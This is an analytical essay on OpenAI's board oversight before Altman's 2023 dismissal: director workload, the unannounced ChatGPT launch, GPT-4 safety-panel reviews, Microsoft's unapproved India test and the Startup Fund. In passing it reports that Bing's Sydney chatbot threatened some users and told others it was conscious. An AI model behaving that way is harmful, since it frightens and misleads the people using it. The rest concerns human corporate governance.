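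Staff can also bring problems to a board. On its 2020 tax return, OpenAI reported that the nonprofit had no written whistleblower policy. Such a policy normally tells employees how to raise a concern and protects them from retaliation. The 2023 return lists one but doesn't include the date OpenAI adopted it. Without one, employees could still approach directors informally, but they would have had to decide for themselves whom to trust.

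The nonprofit had very little money for governance. It spent $2.87 million in 2023, of which $2.64 million went to grants for universities, charities and other outside projects. The remaining amount, about $225,000, covered everything else, including accounting.

### What the directors had to oversee

OpenAI had about 100 employees when it announced the capped-profit company in March 2019 and about 700 by November 2023. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and had raised its total investment to about $13 billion by the time the board dismissed Altman.

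OpenAI had little to sell in 2019. It first offered outside developers access to its GPT-3 language model in 2020, in a private trial. According to the 2020 tax return, OpenAI chose the developers and reviewed every app before it went live. Directors could, in principle, have looked through a list of those apps to learn how people were using the technology.

ChatGPT made that impossible. Fan and Nguyen recount that more than 100 million people signed up within two months of its release in November 2022. In October 2023 Altman told employees that revenue was running at an annual rate of $1.3 billion, according to a report by The Information that securitiex reproduced in *Complex forecast topic*. Three years earlier, the company had only a handful of selected customers.

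The company's sales did not pass through the nonprofit, so the nonprofit's revenue was only $44,485 in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. Directors who read only the nonprofit's accounts would have seen a small organisation living off its savings. To follow the business they controlled, the directors needed separate reports from the company's managers.

### How much outside attention the board lost

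At the start of 2023 the board had nine directors, six of them from outside the company. After Hurd left on 31 May it had six, three of them from outside. If each outside director gave the same number of hours a week throughout, their total time fell by half, while the board shrank by a third.

Using the tax returns' figure of three hours each, the directors' total time fell from 18 hours a week to nine when three of the six left. The three-hour figure is very doubtful, but the total would have fallen by about half whatever the true figure, provided the directors gave roughly equal time. If the three who left had given one hour each and the three who stayed had given five, the total would have fallen only from 18 hours to 15. If all six had given equal time, the remaining three would each have had to double their hours to make up the loss.

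The change since 2019 is much larger. In March 2019 OpenAI had five outside directors for about 100 employees, or 0.05*h* for each employee. In November 2023 it had three for about 700, or roughly 0.004*h*, a fall of more than 90%. This exaggerates the problem, because boards don't supervise employees one by one. With a good chief executive and clear reports, the same few directors can govern a much bigger company. But the calculation shows how much more the outside directors had come to rely on those reports.

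Three hours a week is also low by the standards of large companies. Surveys by the National Association of Corporate Directors, an American membership body, have generally found that public-company directors spend roughly 250 hours a year on each board, or almost five hours a week. OpenAI's figure comes to 156 hours a year, more than a third less. Both figures are estimates, and public-company directors have to spend time on legal filings that private companies don't have to make. But they usually have established committees and internal auditors to help them, and few of their companies were growing as quickly as OpenAI.

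### Whether the directors had enough experience

Sue Yoon, a former director with a background in startups and robotics, has been dismissive of her fellow directors, and Sutskever also came to see the board as inexperienced. Yoon's judgement is most useful for the people she served with. By Loeber's dates, she joined in September 2018 and left in November 2019, so she overlapped with D'Angelo, McCauley and Hoffman but not with Hurd or Toner. She also left before OpenAI released a commercial product, so she cannot have seen, as a director, how any of them handled ChatGPT.

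The 2022 board had two outside directors who knew the technology business unusually well. D'Angelo had been chief technology officer of Facebook and had run Quora for years. Hoffman had co-founded LinkedIn and invested in many other startups.

Hurd had worked for the CIA before his six years in the House of Representatives. He could tell his colleagues how officials were likely to react to a powerful new technology and which uses of it would worry the security agencies.

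Toner and McCauley were less well known, and much of the public criticism in November 2023 fell on them. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy before Georgetown and had never run a big company, but she had spent much of her career on AI policy, which was directly relevant to the board's mission. McCauley's experience is harder to assess from her public record. She had founded technology businesses, but none as prominent as Quora or LinkedIn. By 2023 she had been on OpenAI's board for about five years, longer than any other outside director except perhaps D'Angelo, and had watched the company change from a research laboratory into a business.

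The board that dismissed Altman had a narrower range of experience than the one that oversaw the release of ChatGPT. It had lost Hoffman's knowledge of investors and Hurd's knowledge of government. D'Angelo was the only remaining outside director who had run a well-known technology company.

The directors who remained were better prepared to judge whether OpenAI was keeping to its mission than to manage the consequences of removing its chief executive. Toner and McCauley knew the arguments about AI risk, D'Angelo understood the products, and Sutskever knew the research better than almost anyone. None of them had Altman's experience with founders and investors. He had led Y Combinator, a company that funds and advises startups, for about five years, and several of the people who helped him return to OpenAI were friends from the startup industry.

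## What directors knew before ChatGPT was released

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when its board still had nine members. Toner has since said that the board found out on Twitter, which is probably her best-remembered complaint about Altman. At least three of the six outside directors do seem to have heard nothing beforehand, but her claim can't be true of the whole board, because the other three directors were running the company. OpenAI's defenders have not really disputed that some outside directors weren't told, and argue instead that there was little to tell.

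### How OpenAI came to release ChatGPT

For much of 2022 OpenAI was preparing GPT-4, a much stronger model than any it then sold. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a deposition in which Toner recalled that the board saw a demonstration of GPT-4 that summer. Microsoft's leaders saw one too. In a draft of a book he was co-writing in 2023, Nadella described a "hush-hush demo" that Altman gave at Bill Gates's house on 24 August. The directors had therefore seen a better model than the one OpenAI released to the public in November, and had a fair idea of how fast the technology was improving.

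The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's executives changed the plan in mid-November 2022, telling staff to release a chatbot quickly, and that ChatGPT was ready 13 days later. Some executives feared that a competitor would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready. The newspaper attributed the decision to the top executives as a group, so Altman's role is unclear, though he was responsible for the decision as chief executive.

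ChatGPT ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which OpenAI had trained further to hold a conversation. Outside developers had been able to build GPT-3.5 into their own programs since March 2022, but now anyone could sign up to use the model for free on a web page. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview and asked users for feedback. It also warned them that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers and sometimes went along with harmful requests.

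Few people at OpenAI expected much from ChatGPT. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that the company described the release internally as a "low-key research preview" and that the highest guess in an office betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week. ChatGPT had a million users in five days. Sutskever told MIT Technology Review in October 2023 that he had not known whether it was any good and had worried that people would find it boring.

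When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it had been negotiating a $10 billion investment from Microsoft since the summer. In a court filing that Heath quotes, Musk's lawyers wrote that Microsoft had told Altman OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure the money. That is an opponent's summary, and a free preview would not have earned revenue directly. But a public success could only help OpenAI in those talks, whether or not anyone planned it that way.

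### The testimony of Toner, Zilis and McCauley

Toner made the claim in *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, an interview The TED AI Show released on 28 May 2024. Asked for examples of Altman withholding information, she first said that nobody had told the board about ChatGPT in advance. Many news stories followed, including the South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*, but all were based on the same interview. Toner was not under oath, and she was defending a decision that had led to her losing her seat on the board.

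She repeated the claim in more detail under oath in a deposition, which the jury in *Musk v. Altman* watched on 6 May 2026. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reported that she learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She said she was not surprised, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things." Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) gives much the same account.

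Local News Matters connected Toner's remark to "ChatGPT-4" instead. This is almost certainly a mistake, since she said the directors had seen GPT-4 months before its March 2023 release.

Zilis testified in person the same day. According to Robertson and colleagues, she called the launch "that whole massive thing" and said that OpenAI had gone ahead "without any semblance of board communication". She said that the "entire board" had voiced "extreme concern" and that this was the first worry about Altman she had raised internally. Lopatto, Peters and Field (2026) add in *OpenAI* that the directors discussed the matter at a board meeting. Neither account gives the meeting's date, but Zilis's term ended on 25 February 2023, so if she attended as a director, the meeting took place within three months of the launch.

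Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) placed her remarks in the period when OpenAI was preparing the release, which would mean that the directors knew about it and objected beforehand. The longer quotation from Robertson and colleagues makes better sense as a complaint about something that had already happened. The word "massive" supports this reading, since hardly anyone would have used it on 30 November, the day of the release. The directors probably became alarmed as they watched the number of users climb.

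Zilis works at Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. After he left OpenAI's board in 2018, she asked him whether she should stay close to its founders "to keep information flowing", and he said yes. She told the court that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with him once she became a director. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, she was initially a co-plaintiff in his case but withdrew before the trial. She had texted a friend that she had to resign from OpenAI's board because of Musk's "effort", apparently his plan for a rival AI company.

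Musk's lawyers represented her at the trial. Robertson and colleagues noticed that her answers often differed slightly from those in her deposition, and OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, pressed her hard on the differences. But the main points of the cross-examination listed by Local News Matters were about Musk's dealings with OpenAI and her vote for the 2023 Microsoft agreement, not about ChatGPT.

There are also reasons to believe Zilis. She had left the board months before it dismissed Altman, so unlike Toner she had no vote to justify. She considered Altman a friend and sent him a warm message the weekend of his dismissal.

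McCauley's evidence is weaker. At her deposition, a lawyer listed incidents that might have led to the dismissal and asked whether one was Altman's failure to inform the board before ChatGPT's release. She answered "Yes" under oath, but the lawyer had supplied the fact. Jurors saw parts of the recorded deposition on 7 May 2026. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she also told the court that the directors had little confidence in the information they received, which they mainly relied on to oversee the business.

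The agreement between Toner and McCauley makes their accounts only a little more credible, because they were allies who voted together and later wrote a joint article about it. Zilis's agreement adds more credibility, since her loyalties were to others. All three gave evidence years later, when ChatGPT was famous and Toner's version had been in the news, so their memories may not be fully independent.

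### What "the board did not know" can mean

Some directors knew about ChatGPT before its release, so the statement that the board did not know is literally false. Altman and Brockman ran the company, and Sutskever's comments to MIT Technology Review show that he had formed an opinion of ChatGPT before the public saw it. Toner evidently uses "the board" to mean the directors who depended on those three for news. Zilis's "entire board" should be read the same way, since Altman is very unlikely to have voiced extreme concern about his own failure to inform the board.

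A narrower claim is that OpenAI's executives told none of the outside directors about ChatGPT before its release. Toner and Zilis support this directly, and McCauley by assent. No testimony about this from Hoffman, D'Angelo or Hurd has come to light. If Zilis was right that everyone complained, those three presumably did not know either, but that relies on one witness's account of other people.

Hoffman and D'Angelo could easily have heard something informally. Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board and had helped OpenAI make its first deal with Microsoft, but relations with him were strained that autumn. In messages from October 2022 that Heath reproduces, Sutskever told Altman and Brockman he felt "betrayed" by Hoffman's founding of Inflection. D'Angelo, as a customer, had contacts among the staff, and Toner thought he had become more engaged as a director after seeing GPT-4. None of this shows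 that either man knew about ChatGPT, and nothing useful has emerged about Hurd.

The most modest claim, that management did not consult the board as a body, is the best supported. Zilis said that the broad release was never discussed with the nonprofit's board. That would be true even if Altman had mentioned the chatbot informally to Hoffman. Nobody has produced an email, slide or minutes that contradict the claim. A message to the directors from November 2022 would have badly embarrassed Toner, so OpenAI has had good reason to look for one.

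### The replies from OpenAI and Altman

The TED AI Show sent Altman a transcript a few hours before publishing the interview and invited him to respond. Bret Taylor, by then the chairman of OpenAI's board, replied instead. He said he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues". He cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had concluded that the old board had not based its decision on worries about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the speed of development, the company's finances, or what it told investors, customers or business partners. He added that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return and the old board's resignation, and that OpenAI remained focused on its mission.

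Taylor did not mention ChatGPT. WilmerHale's conclusion doesn't contradict Toner either, because the list leaves out what Altman told his own directors, which was her complaint. WilmerHale also found a "loss of trust" between the board and Altman, as Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter* noted. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's request for comment, according to Hetzner's *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024).

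Taylor and Summers replied more fully in The Economist soon afterwards, this time addressing the launch. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project to learn how useful its models were in conversation. The underlying model, GPT-3.5, had already been available for more than eight months. The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members* also reports their argument that nobody could have foreseen ChatGPT's commercial success. They said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact.

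Neither man was a director in 2022, so they had no first-hand knowledge of what Altman had told the board. Their experience of him in 2024 is also poor evidence about 2022, since a chief executive who has just lost his job over candour will probably be careful with the next board. Notably, they defended the silence as reasonable and did not dispute that it happened. WilmerHale had reviewed more than 30,000 documents for them, so they were well placed to deny the story if it was wrong.

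Altman spoke only in general terms at the trial. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). He also said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings" with the old board. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he acknowledged having heard people call him deceptive.

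The running account by Lopatto and Field does not record anyone asking Altman who knew about ChatGPT before its release. Molo spent more than ten minutes on the people who had called Altman a liar, until the judge wanted him to move on. Molo could have asked which directors Altman had told, and when.

### Whether an ordinary board would have expected notice

Altman had to decide what to tell the directors in November 2022, when his staff were betting that ChatGPT would get 100,000 users at most. The board's ignorance of the product sounded absurd later, after ChatGPT had become one of the fastest-growing products in history.

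An ordinary software company's directors would not expect to approve a free trial of a new product. They might hear about it in the chief executive's next update or at the next quarterly meeting. The ChatGPT project took less than two weeks, so it could have begun and ended between two board meetings without anyone hiding it. It was also not OpenAI's first release to the general public, since the company had opened its image generator, DALL-E 2, to everyone two months earlier. Knowing whether the directors had notice of that release would show whether the silence about ChatGPT departed from normal practice.

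Unlike an ordinary board, however, OpenAI's existed to make sure that the company's AI was safe and benefited everyone, and a public release was one of the main ways the company could fail to do that. The company knew that ChatGPT would sometimes comply with harmful requests, because it told users so on the day of its release. If the executives hurried because of a competitor, that was the kind of choice the directors were there to oversee. OpenAI's Charter expresses concern that the late stages of building AGI could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. Releasing a chatbot early therefore did not breach the Charter, but a director who took it seriously would have wanted to know about the release.

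The argument that the technology was already available is fair but incomplete. Someone determined to misuse GPT-3.5 could have signed up as a developer months before. ChatGPT gave a version of it to people who had never used a language model and might believe its answers. The company also expected few users, which made the release seem less dangerous, because a flawed chatbot does less harm with 100,000 users than with 100 million. But anyone could sign up, so the company was relying on its own forecast that the audience would be small.

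David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk about how nonprofit boards normally work. He said a board oversees a nonprofit's officers but does not manage the organisation itself. He also called it unacceptable for a chief executive to fail to give the board complete and reliable information, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Musk's lawyers had paid him at least $300,000 by then, and he based his opinions on facts they asked him to assume. Still, his distinction is sensible. Choosing ChatGPT's release date was management's job, but the directors needed to know about the release to oversee management.

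Altman might have had a reason to be discreet. In July 2022 Zilis had told him and Brockman that Musk was the father of her children, and Altman testified that keeping her on the board was "a close call". Hoffman had just founded a competitor. If Altman was worried about leaks, he could have asked those two to step aside and told the other four directors about the launch. But nobody at OpenAI seems to have said that fear of leaks was the reason, and that explanation would fit badly with the claim that the launch was too minor to mention.

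Given what people knew at the time, someone should have told the directors, which would have taken only a short email. Not doing so was a fairly small fault that would not have justified dismissing anybody, and Toner has never suggested that it would. She described it as one example among many, and said that Altman could always find an innocent explanation for any single incident.

### What the silence suggests about Altman

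Toner testified that being kept uninformed had convinced her Altman was "not motivated" to help the directors oversee the company, Robertson and colleagues reported. She may well be right, but the ChatGPT launch is weak evidence for it. People in a hurry forget to tell others about things they think are minor. Brockman and Sutskever were also directors, and apparently neither of them told the outside directors. It therefore seems more likely that nobody at the company thought informing the board was their job than that Altman was keeping the launch secret.

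If Zilis's account is accurate, Altman knew from the directors' complaint by late February 2023 that they expected to be told about releases. Haste is therefore a less plausible explanation for anything important he failed to tell them after that, including about safety reviews of GPT-4.

Toner's remark that she was "used to" being uninformed also raises the question of whether the directors did enough to stay informed. She had been on the board for nearly 15 months when ChatGPT came out, and McCauley for about four years. They could have asked management to tell them about every public release a week ahead. Toner said in 2024 that the board had tried to set up better structures and processes before the dismissal, but she did not say whether such a rule was among them. If the directors had made one before November 2022, management would have had to tell them about ChatGPT regardless of how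 important it seemed.

### What the directors could have done with notice

With even a few days' warning, the outside directors could have delayed ChatGPT's release. Under the 2016 bylaws, two of them could have called a meeting in time, and they held six of the nine votes, enough to outvote the insiders.

The directors probably would not have objected to ChatGPT's release if they had been told about it beforehand. The tax return lists three hours a week for each director, which suggests the six of them had about 35 hours in total for OpenAI business in the two weeks before the launch. That was enough time to read a summary of the safety tests and ask some questions. They could have asked how often ChatGPT still answered dangerous requests, who would watch for misuse, how quickly the company could switch it off, and whether a rumour about a competitor was a good reason to hurry. Reasonable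 answers would most likely have satisfied them, given how modest the plan looked.

The same questions were less useful after ChatGPT's release. By the first week of December a million people were using it, and OpenAI was still negotiating Microsoft's $10 billion investment. Asking Altman in November to wait two weeks would have done OpenAI little harm, but asking him to withdraw the product would have meant a public fight. Despite her concern, Zilis voted for the Microsoft agreement soon afterwards.

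Advance notice would also have given the directors a forecast to check later. If Altman had written that he expected perhaps 100,000 users, they could have compared that with what happened and seen how badly the company could misjudge the effect of its own releases. They could have learned this before the release of GPT-4, the stronger model they had seen in the summer, which was due out within months.

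## What the board was told about GPT-4 safety reviews

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. The outside directors had far more warning of this release than of ChatGPT's. They had seen a demonstration, knew a launch was coming, and discussed some of the model's features at a board meeting. They could also ask about the decisions of a safety panel that reviewed new models. But former directors and journalists' sources say that Altman wrongly told the board the panel had approved certain features, and that he did not mention a test that had bypassed the panel.

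### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft jointly ran a panel called the Deployment Safety Board, which was separate from the nonprofit's board of directors. In a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said the two companies had established the panel's processes in 2021.

The companies first agreed on capability thresholds, levels of ability that would trigger a review. A model that reached one had to go to the panel before it was first released or built into a further product. Staff at both companies wrote detailed papers for the panel on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. Where appropriate, these covered outside evaluations and adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The panel also considered what the model could do, because developers often discover a new model's abilities only by trying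 it. Microsoft then ran its own safety review of the finished product.

Microsoft named GPT-4 as one of several models that had gone through this process. The later disputes are therefore about particular features of GPT-4, an early test of the model, and a later version of it, not about whether the panel ever looked at GPT-4.

No public list of the panel's members has been found. Membership matters because an OpenAI executive on the panel would have known its decisions firsthand, while an executive outside it might have repeated a colleague's mistake.

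It is also unclear how the panel's decisions were supposed to reach OpenAI's directors. Microsoft's description of the process doesn't mention the panel reporting to the directors, so they probably depended on Altman and his staff for the results. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, chaired a Responsible AI Council that brought senior managers together with research, engineering and policy teams. OpenAI's nonprofit board, by contrast, had no known safety committee.

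Toner did not think highly of the panel's early work. According to Robertson and colleagues, she said in her deposition that making AI models was like alchemy, with no clear-cut way to test whether one was safe, and that the panel's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Although the panel's approval was far from proof that a feature was safe, it did show that people who knew the model had examined the feature and accepted the risk. An outside director with a few hours a week could find out whether the panel had approved GPT-4, even though she could not test the model herself.

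### Altman's assurance in December 2022

The fullest early account of what Altman told the directors comes from a book about OpenAI by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, which the newspaper excerpted in March 2025. According to the summary in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the joint panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents, which showed that the panel had approved only one.

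The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation placed the meeting in December 2022 and reported that the most controversial features had not been approved. The two versions are compatible if the panel had approved only the mildest of the three enhancements. In that case, Altman's assurance was wrong about the two features more likely to worry a director.

Neither version makes clear whether the panel had rejected the two features or had not finished reviewing them. Unfinished reviews would not have been surprising, because GPT-4 was still three months from release. If the reviews were still under way, Altman may have been describing an outcome he expected within weeks, or repeating something a manager had told him. It would be much worse if he told the board that the panel had approved a feature it had rejected.

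Even the milder possibility is a serious mistake in a briefing to directors. They were discussing a few features, and whether the panel had approved each one was a simple factual question. If Altman did not know the answer, he could have said so and checked.

Toner had made a broader version of this complaint before Hagey's account appeared. In her 2024 interview with The TED AI Show, she said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not know how well those processes were working. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, treated Hagey's article as confirmation of the case against Altman. The article adds detail, but it may not be independent of Toner's account, because Hagey relied on insiders who may well have included Toner or her allies. The best independent check would be the panel's own records,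 which both OpenAI and Microsoft should have.

Toner's request worked because she knew the panel existed and asked for something specific. To its credit, OpenAI gave her the papers, when a company determined to hide the panel's decisions could have delayed or sent a summary. But this method only works if a director doubts an assurance enough to check it. Altman and his colleagues must have given the board dozens of assurances in a year, and part-time directors could not have asked for documents on all of them.

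After finding the error, the directors could have asked the panel to send them every decision directly rather than through Altman. This would have taken almost no effort, and the outside directors still had a majority that December, so they could have insisted on it. The published accounts of the meeting do not mention such an arrangement.

### Microsoft's test in India

Around the same time, the directors learned that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on the public in India without the panel's approval. Windows Central, summarising Hagey's article, says an employee told an independent director about the test after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it. By Hagey's account, the meeting had lasted six hours. The New Yorker identified the director as McCauley and reported that the employee spoke to her as she was leaving.

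Signs of a test in India had been public for some time, though few people noticed them. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* reported that Microsoft had apparently tested its Bing chatbot in India and Indonesia in November 2022. Futurism found that by late that month some testers were complaining on Microsoft's own question-and-answer forum. Their complaints resembled those Western users made after the chatbot launched in February 2023, when it threatened some people and told others that it was conscious. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not disclosing the India test at first, or what it learned from it.

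These reports do not prove that the people complaining in November were using GPT-4. Microsoft said in February 2023 that it had been testing a chatbot called Sydney in India since late 2020, using earlier models. Those models may have produced some of the strange behaviour.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in an interview with Kevin Roose of The New York Times that he had been told Microsoft had tested the new model in India without the panel's approval. Microsoft at first disputed this. In June 2024, after Roose's article appeared, Microsoft confirmed that it had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. It also said that the panel had not reviewed these tests beforehand but had approved them later.

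The "release" in India was therefore probably a limited experiment inside an existing chatbot, with an early GPT-4 supplying some of the answers. That is much less alarming than a public launch of the finished model, but members of the public were still using an unreleased model before the panel had reviewed it, which the process was supposed to prevent. This is the best confirmed claim about GPT-4's safety reviews, because the company that ran the test eventually admitted it.

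Microsoft's 2023 paper did not mention the Indian test in its description of the Bing launch, although the company was writing for a government that had asked how it handled safety. The paper listed gradual release among the ways Microsoft had managed Bing's risks, because problems could be found before more people used the product. Microsoft could reasonably argue that small tests make large launches safer. The paper also described extensive adversarial testing with OpenAI, several further rounds on the chatbot itself, content filters and limits on conversation length.

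Microsoft decided to run the test, so the complaint against Altman is only that he did not tell his directors. It is not clear when he found out. If he knew before the meeting, he had good reason to raise it, because OpenAI was then negotiating Microsoft's $10 billion investment, which the companies announced on 23 January 2023. Directors about to vote on that agreement would have wanted to know that their partner had not followed the joint safety process. If the New Yorker's date is right, McCauley heard in time to ask about it before the vote, but only because an employee happened to tell her.

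McCauley might not have heard about the test for months if she had joined the meeting by video or left with Altman beside her. The employee also had to decide, apparently alone and perhaps still without a whistleblower policy, that a director should know. Most employees would hesitate to tell a director about something their chief executive had just left out of a long briefing.

### Warnings from staff after GPT-4's release

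After GPT-4 came out, Jan Leike, who led research at OpenAI on keeping AI systems under human control, emailed the board directly. The New Yorker reported his email and a call from McCauley for the board to scrutinise the company more closely. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote publicly that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

An email from a senior researcher is much better evidence for a board than a remark in a corridor, because the directors can reread it, share it and ask its author to explain. Leike also knew the safety work firsthand. But he was competing with other teams for staff and computing power, and research leaders often think their own field deserves more of both. To judge whether he was right, the directors would have needed to see how OpenAI divided its resources and what its safety tests had found.

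McCauley's deposition helps explain why she wanted more scrutiny. She had joined the board in 2018 "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure, which she thought could resist pressure from investors. But the structure depended on the company's leaders to keep the directors informed, and she came to have "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reported. She described several concerns about Altman, including dishonesty, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior managers. She also said the directors heard that others at OpenAI were copying his behaviour, and that the directors expected the stakes for AI safety to become much higher.

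To check more of what Altman told it, the board would have had to request more documents and talk with staff more often while it was losing half its outside directors.

### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

On 6 November 2023, 11 days before the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could handle much longer documents. Before the release, Altman and Murati disagreed about whether it needed to go to the Deployment Safety Board. Murati gave the only sworn first-hand account of this episode that the jury in *Musk v. Altman* is known to have heard.

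In a recorded deposition shown on 6 May 2026, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model could skip the panel. A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, and she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Press reports of the deposition generally refer only to a new model, but Hagey's article and Musk's lawyers identified it as GPT-4 Turbo.

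Murati had checked Altman's statement with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's general counsel. Kwon replied in writing, and she found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath that CEO Sam Altman* (2026). According to thezvi's summary of Hagey's version, Kwon denied saying what Altman attributed to him.

Murati's testimony is strong evidence that Altman's statement was wrong. She was describing her own conversation, and she had checked what Altman said with Kwon, the person most likely to know. Kwon worked for Altman and had no obvious reason to contradict him falsely. The testimony is weaker evidence that Altman lied, because he might have misunderstood Kwon or spoken to another lawyer, and Murati could testify only to what she understood. If Altman made an honest mistake, he was still careless about an important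 point, since he was using the supposed legal advice to justify skipping a safety review.

People could honestly disagree about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a full review. It was a new version of a model that the panel had already examined, and the companies' thresholds depended on what a model could do. If Turbo had no dangerous new abilities, a full review might have added little. Even thezvi, who thought the board was right to dismiss Altman, wrote that the decision not to go to the panel "was not crazy". Altman could have made that case to Murati without mentioning the lawyers.

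Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further than Murati, contending at the trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. But AI Directory reports that Murati testified that she made sure the model went through the panel anyway. AI Directory is a minor source, and its short summary may omit details such as whether the panel finished before the release. Still, Murati's account deserves more weight than a lawyer's contention, because she ran the technical side of the company and had no evident reason to protect Altman on this point.

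The difference also affects how to read the evidence of David Schizer, a nonprofit expert paid by Musk's side. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released the model without a review and misled people about it. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. If the panel did review GPT-4 Turbo, the first assumption was false, but a board would still be concerned if the chief executive had given a colleague a false reason for avoiding a safety check.

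OpenAI has responded that the matter was minor, and Murati's testimony gives that some support. According to TechYes (2026), she said her criticism of Altman was "completely management related" and that she had wanted him to lead clearly and not undermine her work. She presented the episode as an example of how hard he made her job, and did not describe GPT-4 Turbo as dangerous.

Altman made the disputed statement to an executive, so the directors would not have heard it in a board briefing. Murati caught the problem because she could message the general counsel and knew enough to question the answer. The outside directors learned of it only through Sutskever, who collected examples of Altman's conduct, many supported by screenshots from Murati. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he confirmed under oath that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo. The board would probably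 never have known if Murati and Sutskever had kept their complaints to themselves.

### How much the missed reviews mattered

None of these episodes is reported to have led to a security crisis. OpenAI said it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer before its release and had asked more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour. Bing's chatbot embarrassed Microsoft in February 2023, but Microsoft limited the length of conversations within days, and the worst behaviour became much rarer.

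Thezvi argues that the harm from the Indian test could still last, because records of Sydney's behaviour are now in the text companies use to train new models and may influence how those models behave. This is possible, but such an effect would be hard to trace to a small test in India, particularly since Microsoft later launched the same chatbot worldwide with the panel's approval. A review before the test might have caught the problem, or the panel might have approved the chatbot then too.

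OpenAI can fairly argue that little went wrong with the products, but that is a poor defence of what Altman told the directors, who had to do their job before anyone knew how the products would turn out. In December 2022 they could not know whether the unapproved features were harmless or what a more capable model might do in public, so they needed to know which reviews the panel had finished. Since the panel recorded its decisions in writing, OpenAI could have sent the directors a copy each time.

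## The Startup Fund and other interests the board learned of late

In 2023 OpenAI's outside directors learned that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund. OpenAI says he held it temporarily and made no money from it. That may well be true, but Toner says he never told the board he owned it. A director who knew about the Deployment Safety Board could ask for its papers, as Toner did, but a chief executive's private holdings are harder to ask about because he may be the only person with a full list.

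### How a venture fund works

A venture fund buys shares in young companies to sell later, ideally for much more. Most of the money comes from limited partners, such as universities, pension funds and large companies. They promise a sum at the start, called a commitment, and pay it in as the fund needs it. The general partner, usually a small company that the fund's managers own, chooses the investments. OpenAI LP was also a limited partnership, with the nonprofit as its general partner.

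The managers usually charge a yearly fee, often about 2% of the commitments, and take a share of the profits, often 20%, once the limited partners have got their money back.

This example uses invented numbers, not the OpenAI fund's terms. Limited partners commit $100 million to a ten-year fund. A 2% annual fee takes $2 million a year, or $20 million in all, and leaves $80 million to invest. The fund later sells its shares for $300 million. The limited partners first get back their $100 million, then the general partner takes 20% of the remaining $200 million, or $40 million, and the limited partners keep the other $160 million. The managers receive $60 million in fees and profits, possibly without risking any of their own money, although the fees also have to cover salaries and rent.

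These terms all depend on contracts, so a general partner can waive its fee or sign away its share of the profits and still control the fund. The owner of a general partner therefore normally controls the fund but may not make money from it.

Some large companies run their own venture funds, which usually invest the company's money and return the profits to it. Altman once called the OpenAI Startup Fund a "corporate venture fund", which would lead most people to expect that arrangement.

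### Who owned and ran the OpenAI Startup Fund

OpenAI announced the fund in 2021 and promised that the startups it backed would get early access to new OpenAI systems. Musk's complaint dates the management company to 16 July that year, and the general partner and the fund itself to 28 July. OpenAI (2025) did not dispute those dates in its formal answer to his lawsuit.

By May 2023 the fund had $175 million in commitments, according to Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024). Its investments included Descript, which makes video-editing software, and Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. Microsoft was one of the limited partners. Quartz, citing the fund's website, reports that OpenAI was not.

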